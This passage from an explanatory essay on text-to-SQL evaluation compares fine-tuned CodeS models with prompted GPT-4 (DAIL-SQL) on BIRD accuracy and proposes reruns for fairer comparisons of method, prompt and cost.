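They do support the narrower conclusion that in late 2023, an open system with 15 billion parameters could roughly match or beat a well-prompted GPT-4 on BIRD's execution accuracy. Model size can't explain the result if GPT-4 is much larger, as most researchers assume. This result doesn't show which system gave better answers, since DAIL-SQL, running on the newer GPT-4o, scored far higher than CodeS on the 100 corrected questions in the 2026 study.

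The numbers do not show that fine-tuning is the better method, because the ranking depends on which model is fine-tuned. In the CodeS paper, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the same BIRD training set, and it scored 53.91 on the development set, slightly below DAIL-SQL's 54.76.

The same paper has a more suitable comparison for that question. It tests each base model with five examples in the prompt, drawn from the training set, and again after fine-tuning on that set. These are EX scores on BIRD's development set, with hints:

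| Base model | Prompted, 5 shots (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 25.36 | 53.91 | 28.6 |
| CodeS-1B | 31.03 | 50.46 | 19.4 |
| CodeS-7B | 44.26 | 57.17 | 12.9 |
| CodeS-15B | 45.44 | 58.47 | 13.0 |

Fine-tuned CodeS-15B leads DAIL-SQL, which prompts GPT-4, by 3.7 points on the development set. This leaderboard gap combines a 13.0-point gain from fine-tuning CodeS-15B with its 9.3-point deficit when both models are prompted.

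Even the 13.0-point gap is specific to this setup. The few-shot prompts kept at most 5 tables with 6 columns each to make room for examples, fewer than the fine-tuned model saw. The few-shot score rose from 39.57 with one example to 43.48 with three and 45.44 with five, so more examples might have narrowed the gap.

Several reruns would settle what remains:

- To test whether the 2.96 points are due to chance, BIRD's maintainers could publish each system's right and wrong marks, grouped by database. This would reveal neither the questions nor the gold queries.
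- To measure the effect of the prompt, someone could give GPT-4 the filtered schema and database values that CodeS receives, and keep DAIL-SQL's examples.
- To compare the methods more fairly, a team could prompt and fine-tune the same open model with the full schema, and spend equal effort on both.
- To compare cost, a team would have to record tokens, time and hardware for both systems, and add CodeS's training. The extra pretraining of the 15-billion-parameter model alone took about 16 days.

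### When a rerun is impossible or unfair

Some of these reruns may no longer be possible, because companies can withdraw closed models, as OpenAI did with Codex, and using a successor changes the experiment. If every comparison includes at least one open model, later researchers can rerun that part of it.

Hidden test sets protect against contamination and repeated tuning, but they make reruns difficult. Li and colleagues could not score CodeS-15B on Spider's test set because the model needed at least 35 GB of graphics memory and the submission platform had 12 GB. Dodge and colleagues recommend that leaderboards also show scores on public questions, so a team can check its copy of a system without using a test submission. BIRD's leaderboard shows both scores for most entries.

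A rerun can also be less fair than the published scores if a team takes more care over its own system than over its rival's. Dodge and colleagues retested a 2018 paper's new model for science questions and the three models it was compared with. The weakest rival needed about two trials to reach its published score, while the new model needed about 20. With more trials, all four models did much better than the paper reported, and which one scored highest depended on the number of trials.

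It is sensible to reproduce the rival's published score before changing anything. Someone rerunning DAIL-SQL could start with its original examples and settings on the September 2023 version of BIRD's development set and check that the score is near 54.76. If it is several points lower, the code, the prompt or the model has probably changed, and beating that copy is weak evidence of beating DAIL-SQL. Its developers may be able to spot the problem, so it is worth sending them the prompt and outputs before publishing.
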